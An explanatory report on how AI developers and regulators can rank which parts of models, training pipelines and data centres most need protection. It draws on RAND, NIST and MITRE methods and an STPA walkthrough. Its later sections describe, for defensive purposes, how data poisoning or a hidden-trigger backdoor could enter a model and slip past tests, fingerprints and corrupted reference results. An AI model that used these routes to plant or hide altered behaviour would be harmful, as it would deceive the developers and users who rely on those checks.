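# Identifying the most sensitive components of AI systems and data centres

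## What an AI system and its data centre consist of

Outsiders might want to steal, alter or disable an advanced AI developer's finished models, the data and code behind them, its research notes, or its buildings full of specialised computers. Identifying the most sensitive components means working out which of these would lead to the worst outcome if a particular adversary compromised them, so that defenders can protect those components most strongly. Security teams inside AI companies do this work, as do the governments and researchers who advise or oversee them.

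Public guidance on the subject is recent. The American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) proposed a scale of attackers and a matching scale of defences for AI models in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) drafted a map of the AI data centre for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. Both papers assume the reader knows the parts of an AI system and its data centre. The easiest way to learn them is to follow one model from its raw data to its users.

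### From raw data to a model in use

Most companies keep the details of this process secret. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six language models that a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released together with their training data, code, logs and intermediate states. Companies that keep their weights secret go through much the same stages. The team's largest model has about 379 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the finished file takes up 758 gigabytes. RAND assumed in 2024 that the files of the most advanced models already took up terabytes, so a leading company's are probably larger.

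The work starts with raw data. The K2 Team collected web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, then added about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text, which is generated by software. The published training data for all six models totals 21.6 terabytes. RAND notes that developers often scrape such data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. The people who influence a model at this stage therefore include web authors and data vendors as well as the engineers who filter and mix the text. Raw files usually sit in large, cheap stores, and the prepared text moves to faster drives for training. On the Alps supercomputer in Switzerland, engineers put datasets on solid-state drives and sent saved copies of the model to high-capacity hard disks, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at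 Scale on Alps* (2026).

Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing power. A program feeds the model sequences of about 8,000 tokens and adjusts the model's parameters at each step so that it predicts each next token a little better. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps. The final parameters are called the model weights. The weights and the architecture, which specifies how the weights are combined, are enough to run the model.

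Hardware fails often during a run of this length, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and often of the state of the optimiser, the routine that adjusts them. *TierCheck* (2026) estimates that a full checkpoint needs 14 bytes for every parameter, including 12 for the optimiser's state and a high-precision master copy of the weights. At that rate, a full checkpoint of the K2 Team's largest model would be about 5.3 terabytes, seven times the size of the finished file. The team saved a checkpoint roughly every 250 steps and deleted most of the older ones to free space, usually keeping one in every 5,000 steps for evaluation. A scheduled job copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. A single training run therefore leaves many copies of a model, and in this case some were on another company's machines.

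Some engineers need the power to change a training run while it is in progress. A monitor checked the training loss, the measure of the model's prediction error, every half hour and restarted the run when the loss jumped. Around step 199,555, for example, the loss rose about twentyfold, from roughly 0.9 to 18. Restarting from the latest checkpoint led to the same spike each time, until the run went back to step 196,000. The team had deliberately given the monitor no guard against such loops, so that repeated failures would bring in an engineer to decide how far to go back. Pretraining the largest model took 40 of these deeper rollbacks.

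After pretraining, the team continued training the model in the same way on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, and lengthened the text it can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to more than 500,000. The team then began post-training, which improves a model at particular kinds of work. They made five copies and trained each by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces whatever succeeds. One copy practised search, another practised using tools, and so on. Each worked in a simulated setting where a program called a verifier scored the result. Merging these five expert models into one took a few minutes, and a last round of training on worked demonstrations fixed the remaining weaknesses. Post-training took about 13 days in all. Its expert models, practice environments, verifiers and demonstrations are part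 of the training pipeline, which is the data, code, graders, tools and steps that turn raw data into a finished model. The K2 Team's pipeline fills 17 code repositories.

Throughout this process, testers load checkpoints and measure what the model can do, and the results influence which data and training method developers choose next. Safety tests follow before release. Evaluation adds scores and logs to the stored files and increases the number of people who can run an unreleased model.

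Engineers often make quantised builds, which store each weight with fewer bits, so that the finished model is cheaper to serve. The K2 Team released 23 of them across its six models, and each is another usable copy. Who has access to the weights depends on the setting. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, a public interface, and installation at another organisation's site. Members of the public who use an interface receive only the model's answers, while an organisation that runs the model on its own premises also holds the weights.

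At every stage of the process, researchers learn what works, such as which mix of data to use or how to scale a setting from a small model to a large one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls this know-how "algorithmic insight" when it materially improves AI systems, and finds it scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

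### Chips, memory and networks

Training and serving both run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units are another. Each accelerator has high-bandwidth memory beside it in the same package. This memory consists of stacked chips that supply data to the processor far faster than a server's ordinary memory, and it has to hold a model's weights while the model runs.

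Each of the K2 Team's servers contains eight Nvidia H200 GPUs with 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory each, two conventional processors and about 1.6 terabytes of ordinary memory. The largest model takes up 758 gigabytes, which is too much for one of these GPUs but fits across all eight. Training needs several times more memory, so the software splits the model and the optimiser's state across many servers. For each layer, every accelerator fetches the parts of the model it lacks from the others, computes, and then discards them.

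That constant exchange requires two kinds of very fast network. Links such as Nvidia's NVLink join accelerators within a server or rack, while InfiniBand or high-speed Ethernet joins servers in different racks. Every GPU in the K2 Team's cluster has its own 400-gigabit-per-second InfiniBand adapter. The cluster also runs other people's jobs, which a scheduling program assigns to servers. Such sharing is common, and it puts the users of one model somewhat close to the hardware that runs another.

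### The four zones of an AI data centre

Guo and Tomlinson divide all this equipment into four zones, a scheme NIST first drew up for scientific supercomputers. NIST published their document, SP 800-239, as an initial public draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September, so the details may change.

The computing zone contains the accelerators, their memory and the networks between them, as well as the software that prepares data, trains models and answers requests. The data storage zone holds everything that must outlast a single computation: raw data, prepared datasets, checkpoints and finished models. Its storage ranges from fast local drives to object storage, which keeps each item whole under its own identifier and can grow very large at modest cost. This zone also exchanges data with external systems, for instance when a model retrieves a company's documents before answering.

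Users and administrators connect through the access zone, which verifies their identity. The zone also houses the AI gateway, which receives requests to a model, filters them, limits their rate and routes them to the right servers. Separate machines in the zone move large datasets in and out. Guo and Tomlinson judge the zone more exposed than its counterpart in a supercomputer because it handles many more outside requests and data sources.

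Administrators use the management zone to configure the machines, schedule jobs, manage accounts and watch for intrusions. A separate network connects the zone to each server's baseboard management controller, a small processor that allows remote control of the server at a level below its operating system.

The map covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain and the personnel to a related effort, although they list supply-chain attacks and disloyal insiders among the threats. An assessor who used only the four zones would have nowhere to place a cooling pump, a chip factory or a technician.

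### What can go wrong, and at whose hands

Security specialists classify harm to any of these parts by three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that a part stays secret, and a developer loses it when an intruder copies a model's weights. Integrity means that a part stays unaltered. Data poisoning, in which someone plants doctored examples in training data, damages the integrity of the data and, through it, that of the model. Faulty hardware can have a similar effect without an attacker. In silent data corruption, a defective chip returns a wrong result and the computation continues. Availability means that a part stays usable, and an attacker can take it away by flooding a model with requests that need a lot of computation.

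How much protection a part needs also depends on who might attack it. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which are summarised below.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hacker |
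| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access | Criminal syndicate; also a lone insider with fewer means but real access |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Standard operation by a leading intelligence service |
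| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

The OC classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. A state that can run OC5 operations will do so against only a handful of targets, but RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

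Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes, and each level includes the measures of those below it. A developer at SL1 relies mostly on good commercial products and its cloud provider's protections. At SL2, it keeps weights only on servers and tracks the copies. SL3 requires two independent layers of security and adds defences against insiders, who may work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard. SL4 requires four layers and builds critical safeguards into hardware, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the weights' storage. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except in production use.

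RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers each level addresses, or most of them. For SL5 it says only that this claim would be plausible, and it judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but split on the highest levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND designed the levels to protect against the theft of weights, so a laboratory could meet SL4 and still be easy to sabotage or shut down.

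Later standards nevertheless build on the scheme. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the five attacker classes and add separate levels for algorithmic insights, so a laboratory could aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic insights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026, adopts the OC5 attacker class and extends the aim to the integrity and availability of models, research, inputs and outputs.

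### Too many parts to protect equally

According to Guo and Tomlinson, networks in AI data centres have to connect tens of thousands of accelerators, at sites where hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. A site with 40,000 accelerators, eight to a server as in the K2 Team's cluster, would have 5,000 servers, 5,000 management controllers and 40,000 network adapters. Most of these run their own low-level software, which somebody has to keep up to date. The system also includes checkpoints, datasets, repositories, verifiers and logs, and the people who work with them. Guo and Tomlinson add that there are no established standards yet for securing such a site.

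Protecting every component to the same level would either leave them all vulnerable or make training models impractical. At SL2, a determined criminal group could compromise any part of the system. Extending SL4 to every component would mean putting four independent layers of defence around each test server and log file. RAND warns that SL4 greatly reduces a developer's productivity and convenience even when it covers only a deliberately small core. A laboratory therefore has to decide which components get the strongest protection.

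## What makes a component sensitive

US law already contains a test for which parts of an AI system most need protecting. Section 6601 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against hostile states. AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The director must identify elements of the AI supply chain, or of the development or product lifecycle, if access to them would either "contribute to progress" by hostile states on advanced AI or give adversaries opportunities to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems or their supply chains.

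A component can pass one of these tests and fail the other. An unpublished method for training models more cheaply passes only the progress test, because it would help a thief build better models but not get into anyone's computers. An administrator's password for the network that controls the servers passes only the compromise test, because it contains nothing about how to build AI. Training code can pass both, because it records the developer's methods and anyone who can edit it can change the resulting model.

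An earlier bill, H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, had only the progress test. Introduced in the House of Representatives on 11 June 2025, it would have had the NSA write a "playbook" against technology theft. The agency would have identified whatever would "meaningfully contribute" to an attacker's progress, including models, their key components and core insights about training and engineering. The bill's definition of theft included copying by insiders and through public interfaces, but not sabotage in which nothing was taken, such as ruining a training run. A Senate bill from November 2025, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, added sabotage and a version of the compromise test.

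The opening clause of Section 6601 mentions only theft, but its detailed instructions mention "theft or sabotage". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reads the section as covering both, which seems right because the compromise test includes integrity and availability.

A more important difference is that both bills included the word "meaningfully" and the enacted law does not. Almost anything contributes a little to an adversary's progress, including a textbook or a single chip, so a literal reading of the law would produce a very long, unranked list. A laboratory that can give its strongest protection to only a few components needs to know how much each component would contribute.

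### The missing guidance

As of early December 2026, the NSA does not appear to have published the guidance. Section 6601 sets no deadline, but the House bill would have required a final report within 270 days and the Senate bill within 365. The law also lets the NSA issue classified guidance, so the guidance may exist without being public.

The job falls to an NSA centre that, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), gained its legal basis in the previous year's defence act. The centre was originally called the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, and an NSA notice still used that name on 20 May 2026. By 20 October, an NSA press release (2026) called it the Super Intelligence Security Center. That release announced advice on handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intent, which is a different subject from section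 6601. The new name probably follows a wider change in federal terms. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) attributes a similar renaming to a presidential direction to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

Congress may give the centre more to do. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee reported on 20 May, would have the centre open a subsidised test-bed where outside researchers could examine companies' unreleased models with the companies' consent. The NSA would share voluntary security guidance based on the results. A three-year pilot would pass intelligence about foreign threats to AI companies that serve the military or the intelligence agencies. The bill would also require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce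 Department licensed exports of US model weights, advanced chips or chipmaking equipment. None of these measures would rank the components inside a laboratory. They may also change before they become law, because the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a House draft dated 8 December, contains its own intelligence act.

### Sensitivity as a difference in outcomes

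Both legal tests compare what an adversary could do with access to a component and what the same adversary could do without it. Sensitivity is the size of that difference in terms of harm:

S(x) = L(K with x) − L(K)

Here x is the component, and K is everything the adversary already has, including knowledge, data, chips, staff and any access to the developer's systems. L is the expected harm from an adversary in that position. "K with x" is the adversary's position after compromising the component by reading, altering or disabling it.

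A component's sensitivity depends on whose losses L includes. A company might count lost revenue while a government counts a lost military lead, so the two could rank the same components differently. Sensitivity also depends on the adversary. Section 6601 covers only hostile states, but a laboratory also has to consider criminals and its own staff, who start with a different K.

Components can also change each other's sensitivity. Suppose a laboratory encrypts its model weights, and a thief who could read them would cause 100 units of harm. The encrypted file and the key are useless without each other, so each has a sensitivity of 0 for a thief who has neither, but together they have a sensitivity of 100. If the thief already has the file, the key alone has a sensitivity of 100. If the laboratory instead keeps two unencrypted copies of the weights, each has a sensitivity of 100 for a thief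 who has neither, but stealing both does no more harm than stealing one. An assessor therefore has to consider combinations of components rather than add up their individual scores.

### What sensitivity is not

Sensitivity is easy to confuse with price and with criticality, which is how much a system's function depends on a component, regardless of who or what causes it to fail. The illustrative judgements below show how much the three can differ, assuming the adversary is a rival state with plenty of chips.

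| Component | Criticality | Purchase price | Harm if stolen | Harm if altered or disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare copy of unreleased weights | Very low, since other copies exist | The cost of the storage | Very high | Low, if nobody uses that copy |
| Cooling pump with no backup | High | Modest | None, apart from the outage | Lost computing until engineers replace it |
| Unpublished training recipe | Low once the model is finished | None, as it is not for sale | High | Low, if researchers notice the change |
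| One accelerator among 100,000 | Very low | Tens of thousands of dollars | Very low | Very low |

Sensitive components can be missed or ranked too low if they are judged only by the effect of their failure or by their book value. A search for parts whose failure would stop the system would pick out a cooling pump but overlook a spare copy of the model weights. Ranking components by their value in the asset register would put an accelerator above the training recipe.

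What an adversary would save by obtaining a component is a better guide to its sensitivity than what the developer spent on it. For example, an adversary can save time and money through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a joint advisory on distillation (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the US civilian cybersecurity agency accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. The agencies say the companies gained much shorter development times and lower spending on training than they would have had without those models' outputs.

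Vulnerability and exposure affect how likely a compromise is. A vulnerability is a weakness through which someone could compromise a component, and exposure is how many people, systems and copies give access to it. A test server with an unpatched flaw and a thousand users is vulnerable and exposed, but compromising it does little harm if it holds nothing an adversary lacks and gives no access to anything important. Patching the server or removing users makes a compromise less likely, but doesn't change the harm a successful attack would do.

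Scoring formulas combine likelihood with harm, but harm is worth estimating separately first. Well-guarded weights are unlikely to leak, so a combined score may rank them below a badly guarded test server. A manager could see the low score as a reason to relax the protections that produced it.

### What raises or lowers it

How sensitive a component is often depends most on what other resources the adversary has. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, so more adversaries could use stolen weights than a stolen training recipe. This is part of the case for protecting weights first. The recipe may be more useful than the weights to a state that already has large data centres, because the state could train many models with it.

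A component's sensitivity also depends on how long the advantage it gives would last. If it gives an adversary a benefit worth h per month, and the adversary would have got something equivalent after T months anyway, its sensitivity is roughly h × T. For example, if a method would save a rival $10 million a month and the rival would have discovered it alone in six months, its sensitivity is about $60 million, counting the rival's gain as the harm. If another laboratory is going to publish the method next month, the figure falls to $10 million. The estimate is too low when the rival can use its head start to make further advances, because the benefit from those advances continues after the secret is out.

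A thief may be unable to read encrypted material until years after stealing it. Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, reports an NSA warning about adversaries who are preparing to decrypt protected information once technology allows. An encrypted file could therefore be sensitive now if its contents will still matter when the thief can read them.

Some losses are also much easier to reverse than others. An administrator can replace a stolen password in minutes, although an intruder may have used it in the meantime. Engineers can repair a disabled cooling system, and they can undo tampering with a training run if they notice it and have a checkpoint from before it began. But a developer cannot take back stolen weights, because the thief can copy them without limit and changing the encryption key afterwards has no effect on a stolen copy.

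A component's sensitivity can vary greatly depending on which security property it loses. An adversary who steals an unreleased model's weights gains the model. One who secretly alters the weights could affect everyone who later uses the model, while one who deletes them may only force the developer to restore a backup. Text that a developer collected from public websites needs little confidentiality, but its integrity matters because an adversary could poison the data. The page for the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes its field as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The first two are mostly failures of integrity, and the third is a failure of confidentiality. An assessor should record a separate value for each property, since a single score would not show which kind of protection the component needs.

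### Hard cases

Anyone can download the weights of the K2 Team's models, so every adversary's K already includes them and stealing another copy adds nothing. This is also true of a dangerous model that has been openly released. L(K) may be high, but guarding the developer's copy does not reduce it. The integrity of the official download still matters, because an attacker who replaced the file could affect everyone who installed it afterwards.

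A published technique is barely sensitive, but a laboratory's unpublished results from using it may be quite sensitive. Many published ideas fail at large scale, so a rival that learned which ones a leading laboratory had kept, and with what settings, could skip months of failed experiments. The assessor should therefore rate the paper and the unpublished results separately.

A single accelerator in a large data centre usually has low sensitivity. A thief who takes one from a site with 100,000 gets 0.001 per cent of the site's computing power, and could perhaps have bought the same chip. Disabling one does little damage, since operators of large sites already deal with failed hardware every day. But an assessor who treats each chip as negligible and adds up the ratings may underrate the whole fleet. Components that can affect many accelerators at once, such as an update that all of them install,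 are more sensitive. A single accelerator also deserves a higher rating if an intruder could use it to read the weights in its memory or to move further into the network.

A training recipe can be sensitive even when the actor who obtains it lacks the computing power to follow it. Recipes are easy to pass on, so a criminal group could sell one to a state that has the chips. A poorly equipped state could also obtain chips later. On a strict reading, the formula gives the recipe zero sensitivity in both cases, because the actor cannot use it yet. K should therefore include what the adversary could plausibly acquire by trade or over time, and L should include the harm that later recipients could do. With those additions, the recipe is less sensitive when held by a criminal group than by a well-equipped state, but still well above zero.

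The list of sensitive components is itself a component. It fails the progress test, because knowing where a laboratory keeps its weights does not help anyone train a model. It can pass the compromise test, because an intruder could use it to decide where to look. Stating that weights are on the list reveals nothing, since anyone could guess that, but a document that named the servers, the people with access and the weakest defences could save an attacker months of searching. H.R. 3919 would have put general guidelines in an unclassified part and allowed a classified annex for detailed methods and intelligence assessments. A laboratory can similarly discuss its method openly and restrict the finished ranking to the people who need it.

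### Whether anyone can measure it

A fair objection to the formula is that nobody can observe its quantities. Rival states hide what they know and how many chips they have, so K is partly guesswork. L depends on what future AI systems will be able to do and how people will use them. Even after a theft, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. For example, the American agencies can see how quickly the six Chinese companies developed their models, but not how long the work would have taken without distillation. Putting numbers on sensitivity could make guesses look more precise than they are.

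A laboratory choosing what to protect first needs only a rough order, and large uncertainties often leave that order intact. Suppose that an assessor puts unreleased weights at 10,000, a training recipe at 3,000 and one accelerator at 1, and that each figure could be ten times too high or too low. The true value for the weights then lies between 1,000 and 100,000, and that for the accelerator between 0.1 and 10, so the weights rank above the accelerator despite the uncertainty. The recipe's range, 300 to 30,000, overlaps with that of the weights, so either could rank higher, and it is sensible to give both the same level of protection.

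This reply works well for the top and bottom of a ranking and less well for the middle. A laboratory also can't use it to decide how much to spend, because the strictest protections slow research, and deciding whether they are worth it requires some idea of the size of the harm as well as its rank. Comparing theft with sabotage is harder still, because the assessor has to weigh a rival's gain against the developer's lost time or a corrupted model. Errors can also affect many components together. If a rival state has far more chips than the assessor believed, every training recipe is more sensitive than the assessor judged, and some may belong above the weights. The assessor should therefore write down the assumption behind each close call, so that others can revise the order when they learn more about the adversary.

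## Finding critical components by working back from the harm

A large AI data centre has too many parts for anyone to estimate each one's sensitivity separately. Engineers who assess aircraft, refineries and weapons often start instead from an unacceptable outcome and trace it back to the parts that could cause it. Several published methods do the same for computer systems. Most measure criticality, so an assessor has to adapt them to identify the components most worth stealing.

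### Listing the parts

A harm can only be traced back to a component that somebody has listed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (March 2026) offers a ready-made list, dividing the AI supply chain into six parts: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The cyber agencies of Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US issued this supply-chain guidance jointly with the Directorate. It advises organisations to keep a bill of materials, which lists the components of a piece of software or an AI system, and a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved.

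The guidance is for any organisation that develops or uses AI, and none of its six parts is dedicated to algorithmic insights, the staff who know them, or the power and cooling systems. A leading laboratory has to protect all of these, so its assessor would have to add them.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from NIST, applies the institute's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework's steps for managing assets include listing an organisation's hardware, software, supplier services and data, and mapping how data flows between them. The map matters most for tracing harm because it can show that the test system reads its models from the same store as the training system, which a list of servers does not show. Another step is to rank the assets by classification, criticality,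 resources and effect on the mission, though the framework gives no formula for combining these criteria.

### Why nearly everything ends up "high"

The US government has had a standard way of classifying its systems since 2004. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, known as FIPS 199, tells federal agencies to rate each type of information by the harm that would follow from losing each of the three security properties:

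SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

SC stands for security category. NIST defines a low impact as a limited adverse effect on individuals or on the organisation's operations or assets. A moderate impact is a serious adverse effect, and a high impact is a severe or catastrophic one. For public information, an agency can mark confidentiality as "not applicable".

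For each property, a system gets the highest rating of any information it holds. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then sets the level of the whole system at the highest of those three ratings. Security specialists call this rule of taking the highest rating the high-water mark. The table applies it to four parts of an imagined laboratory, with illustrative ratings.

| Component | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall level |
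|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store of unreleased weights | High | High | Moderate, since backups exist | High |
| Store of public web text for training | Low | High, since planted text could affect the model | Low | High |
| Safety-test questions and scores | Moderate | High, since false scores could let a dangerous model pass | Low | High |
| Cooling control system | Low | High, since false readings could damage equipment | High | High |

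This result is likely because three properties with three possible ratings give 27 combinations, 19 of which contain at least one "high". Systems that hold many kinds of information are even more likely to reach the top level, because a single highly rated file is enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the sites that train the most advanced models as an unprecedented concentration of value, where weights, proprietary algorithms and training data are kept together. Few systems on such a site would be rated below the top level.

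An agency uses the overall level to choose one of three standard sets of protections, according to *Selecting Security Control Baselines*, a chapter of an earlier edition of NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. All four components in the table would start with the same set. The public web text would get strong secrecy protections it does not need, and the laboratory would be close to protecting everything equally again.

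American military and intelligence systems follow a different rule. *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, keeps the three ratings separate and selects protections for each property. Under this rule, the web text would get strong protection for integrity and little for the other two properties. For civilian agencies, the control *RA-2 Security Categorization* in SP 800-53 has an optional enhancement that ranks systems more finely within a level.

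Keeping the ratings separate helps a laboratory choose the right kind of protection, but all four components are still rated "high" for integrity. The ratings cannot show which alteration would be worst, or how a change to one component would lead to harm elsewhere. They also do not account for what the adversary already has.

### From the mission down to the component, and back up

Criticality analysis separates the components that FIPS 199 leaves in one group. Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues (2018) set out five processes, A to E, in *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (NIST report IR 8179). They derived the idea from an older safety technique in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and rate the consequences.

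In process A, an organisation agrees on a procedure so that the many people involved rate criticality in the same way. Process B covers a whole programme. A programme manager writes down its goals, maps the workflows that serve them and gives each a baseline level of criticality. At an AI laboratory whose goal is to release a safe model on time, training and evaluation would rate highly but the marketing website would not, so its servers would need no detailed analysis for this goal. The manager also considers different operating states. For example, a test system may matter far more in the fortnight before a release than during the rest of the year.

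Process C identifies the systems that one critical workflow needs. For evaluation, these might include the checkpoint store, the accelerators that run the tests, the database of scores and the tool that managers use to approve a release. In process D, engineers divide each system into components such as storage drives, software libraries and the service that verifies users' accounts. Suppliers may have to do part of this, because customers often cannot see inside the products they buy.

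In Process E, the organisation instead traces the effects of a failed or compromised component up through its system to the programme, and then sets the final levels. Paulsen and colleagues include this process because working downwards can miss connections between components, systems and programmes. In the example, the account service may look like a minor part of each of the checkpoint store, the score database and the approval tool. Tracing upwards would show that all three depend on it, which is a good reason to raise its level.

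The final review also takes account of a system's existing protections. This helps with planning, but it could again give well-guarded weights a low score. Recording both the baseline and final levels would avoid that.

The current edition of SP 800-53 includes criticality analysis as control RA-9. NIST's text for the control also treats any component that gives unmediated access to a critical component as critical. This rule suits AI laboratories, where an administrator's account with direct access to the weights would count as critical even if no workflow would stop without it.

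### Crown jewels and the four levels of mission loss

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, developed a related method called crown jewels analysis. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) applies it to the equipment that controls physical processes. The paper defines a crown jewel as a device that can make a mission fail if it fails or does not perform as intended.

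The method produces a map with four tiers. Mission objectives are at the top, then the operational tasks that achieve them, the system functions those tasks need, and the assets that provide those functions. In one example, the mission is to cool essential equipment. If the operators' workstations fail, the control devices could become unmanageable and staff could lose local control of the cooling, which could degrade the mission.

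Experts from across the organisation weight each link by how much losing the lower item would harm the upper one. Software can then simulate the failure of one asset, or several at once, and calculate the effect on the mission. An earlier MITRE presentation on healthcare (2021) describes reading the map down to find dependencies and up to find impacts. According to the presentation, the analysis confirms known crown jewels and reveals unexpected ones. The main additions to NIST's process are the weighted links and the simulation of simultaneous failures.

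Kertzner and colleagues take their scale of impact from the US Defense Department's acquisition guidebook. Level I is total mission failure, Level II is significant degradation, Level III is a partial loss of capability that people can work around, and Level IV is negligible or no loss. Suppose a laboratory's mission is to finish training a model by a certain date. Losing every checkpoint late in the run would be Level I, and losing half the cooling for a month might be Level II. A broken job scheduler would be Level III if engineers could assign the jobs by hand, and one failed accelerator would be Level IV. Crown jewels analysis looks mainly for Level I dependencies but also records those at Level II. The scale ties each rating to a stated mission more closely than FIPS 199 does, and it requires the assessor to consider whether there is a workaround.

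The same scale can badly underrate theft. If a thief copies a spare set of unreleased weights, training continues and the model is finished on time, so the theft is Level IV for that mission. The laboratory can correct this by adding an objective, such as keeping the weights from any rival state. Each readable copy of the weights then becomes a crown jewel, because the objective fails if a rival state obtains any one of them. The choice of objectives can therefore affect the ranking more than how carefully experts weight the links.

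Little public evidence shows how well these methods identify the components that later turn out to matter. Paulsen and colleagues built their model by comparing existing methods and checked the result against security publications, but did not test its rankings on real incidents. MITRE said in a 2021 presentation that its sponsors had used crown jewels analysis for more than 12 years, which suggests that organisations find it practical.

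### Tracing an altered model with STPA

Both of these methods trace how the failure of one part stops the parts that depend on it from working. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also covers cases in which every part works as designed and the outcome is still unacceptable. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for safety, and she and William Young later adapted it to security. STPA treats an accident or a breach as a failure of control, in which a person or a piece of software gave a wrong instruction or failed to give a necessary one.

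Suppose a laboratory wants to know which components could let someone secretly alter a model before its release. The analyst starts with the loss, which is an outcome the laboratory cannot accept. Here the loss is that users receive a model with harmful behaviour that someone planted. The analyst then defines hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss. One hazard is that the laboratory approves a model that differs from the one its developers meant to build.

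The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process, the instructions they give and the feedback they receive. In this case, training engineers start, stop and roll back the run, and receive logs and measurements of the model's error. Evaluators choose the tests and receive scores. A release manager receives the evaluators' report and approves the model, and release engineers publish the file.

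The analyst examines each instruction for unsafe control actions, which are instructions that lead to a hazard in some circumstances. STPA looks for four kinds of error:

- Someone fails to give a necessary instruction, for example if nobody orders tests of the compressed version that users will receive.
- Someone gives an instruction that is unsafe in the circumstances. The manager might approve a release when the file awaiting publication is not the file the evaluators tested.
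- The timing or order is wrong, as when the manager approves the model before the tests have finished.
- An action stops too soon or continues too long, as when testing ends before the last round of training.

Finally, the analyst works out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The manager might approve an altered model because the scores were false, because the tests did not trigger the planted behaviour, or because someone replaced the file after testing. The analyst uses these scenarios to identify particular components. The loss occurs only if somebody changes the model and the checks miss the change, so the table lists both the components involved in changing the model and those involved in checking it.

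| Stage | Components through which a change could enter | Components that should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Web text, purchased datasets, filtering code | Records of where the data came from, tests on an isolated system |
| Training | Training code, graders, software libraries | Code reviews, training logs, evaluation of intermediate checkpoints |
| Storage and conversion | Checkpoint store, tools that merge or compress models | File fingerprints, registry of approved versions |
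| Evaluation | None, if evaluators only read the model | Test questions, scoring code, reference results |
| Release | Publishing tool, download server | Comparison of the published file with the tested one |

The right-hand column contains components that a search for valuable assets could overlook. A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. Anyone can recalculate it to check that a download matches the original. The joint guidance points out that this only verifies a file against its source, so it misses any change made before publication. If someone planted a behaviour during training, the finished model would still have a valid fingerprint.

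Tests can miss such a change too. The guidance describes models with a hidden trigger that behave normally until the trigger appears. It also warns that comparing a model with reference data is useless if someone has corrupted that data too. A small file of expected test results costs almost nothing and would help a rival very little, but for this harm its integrity may matter nearly as much as that of the weights.

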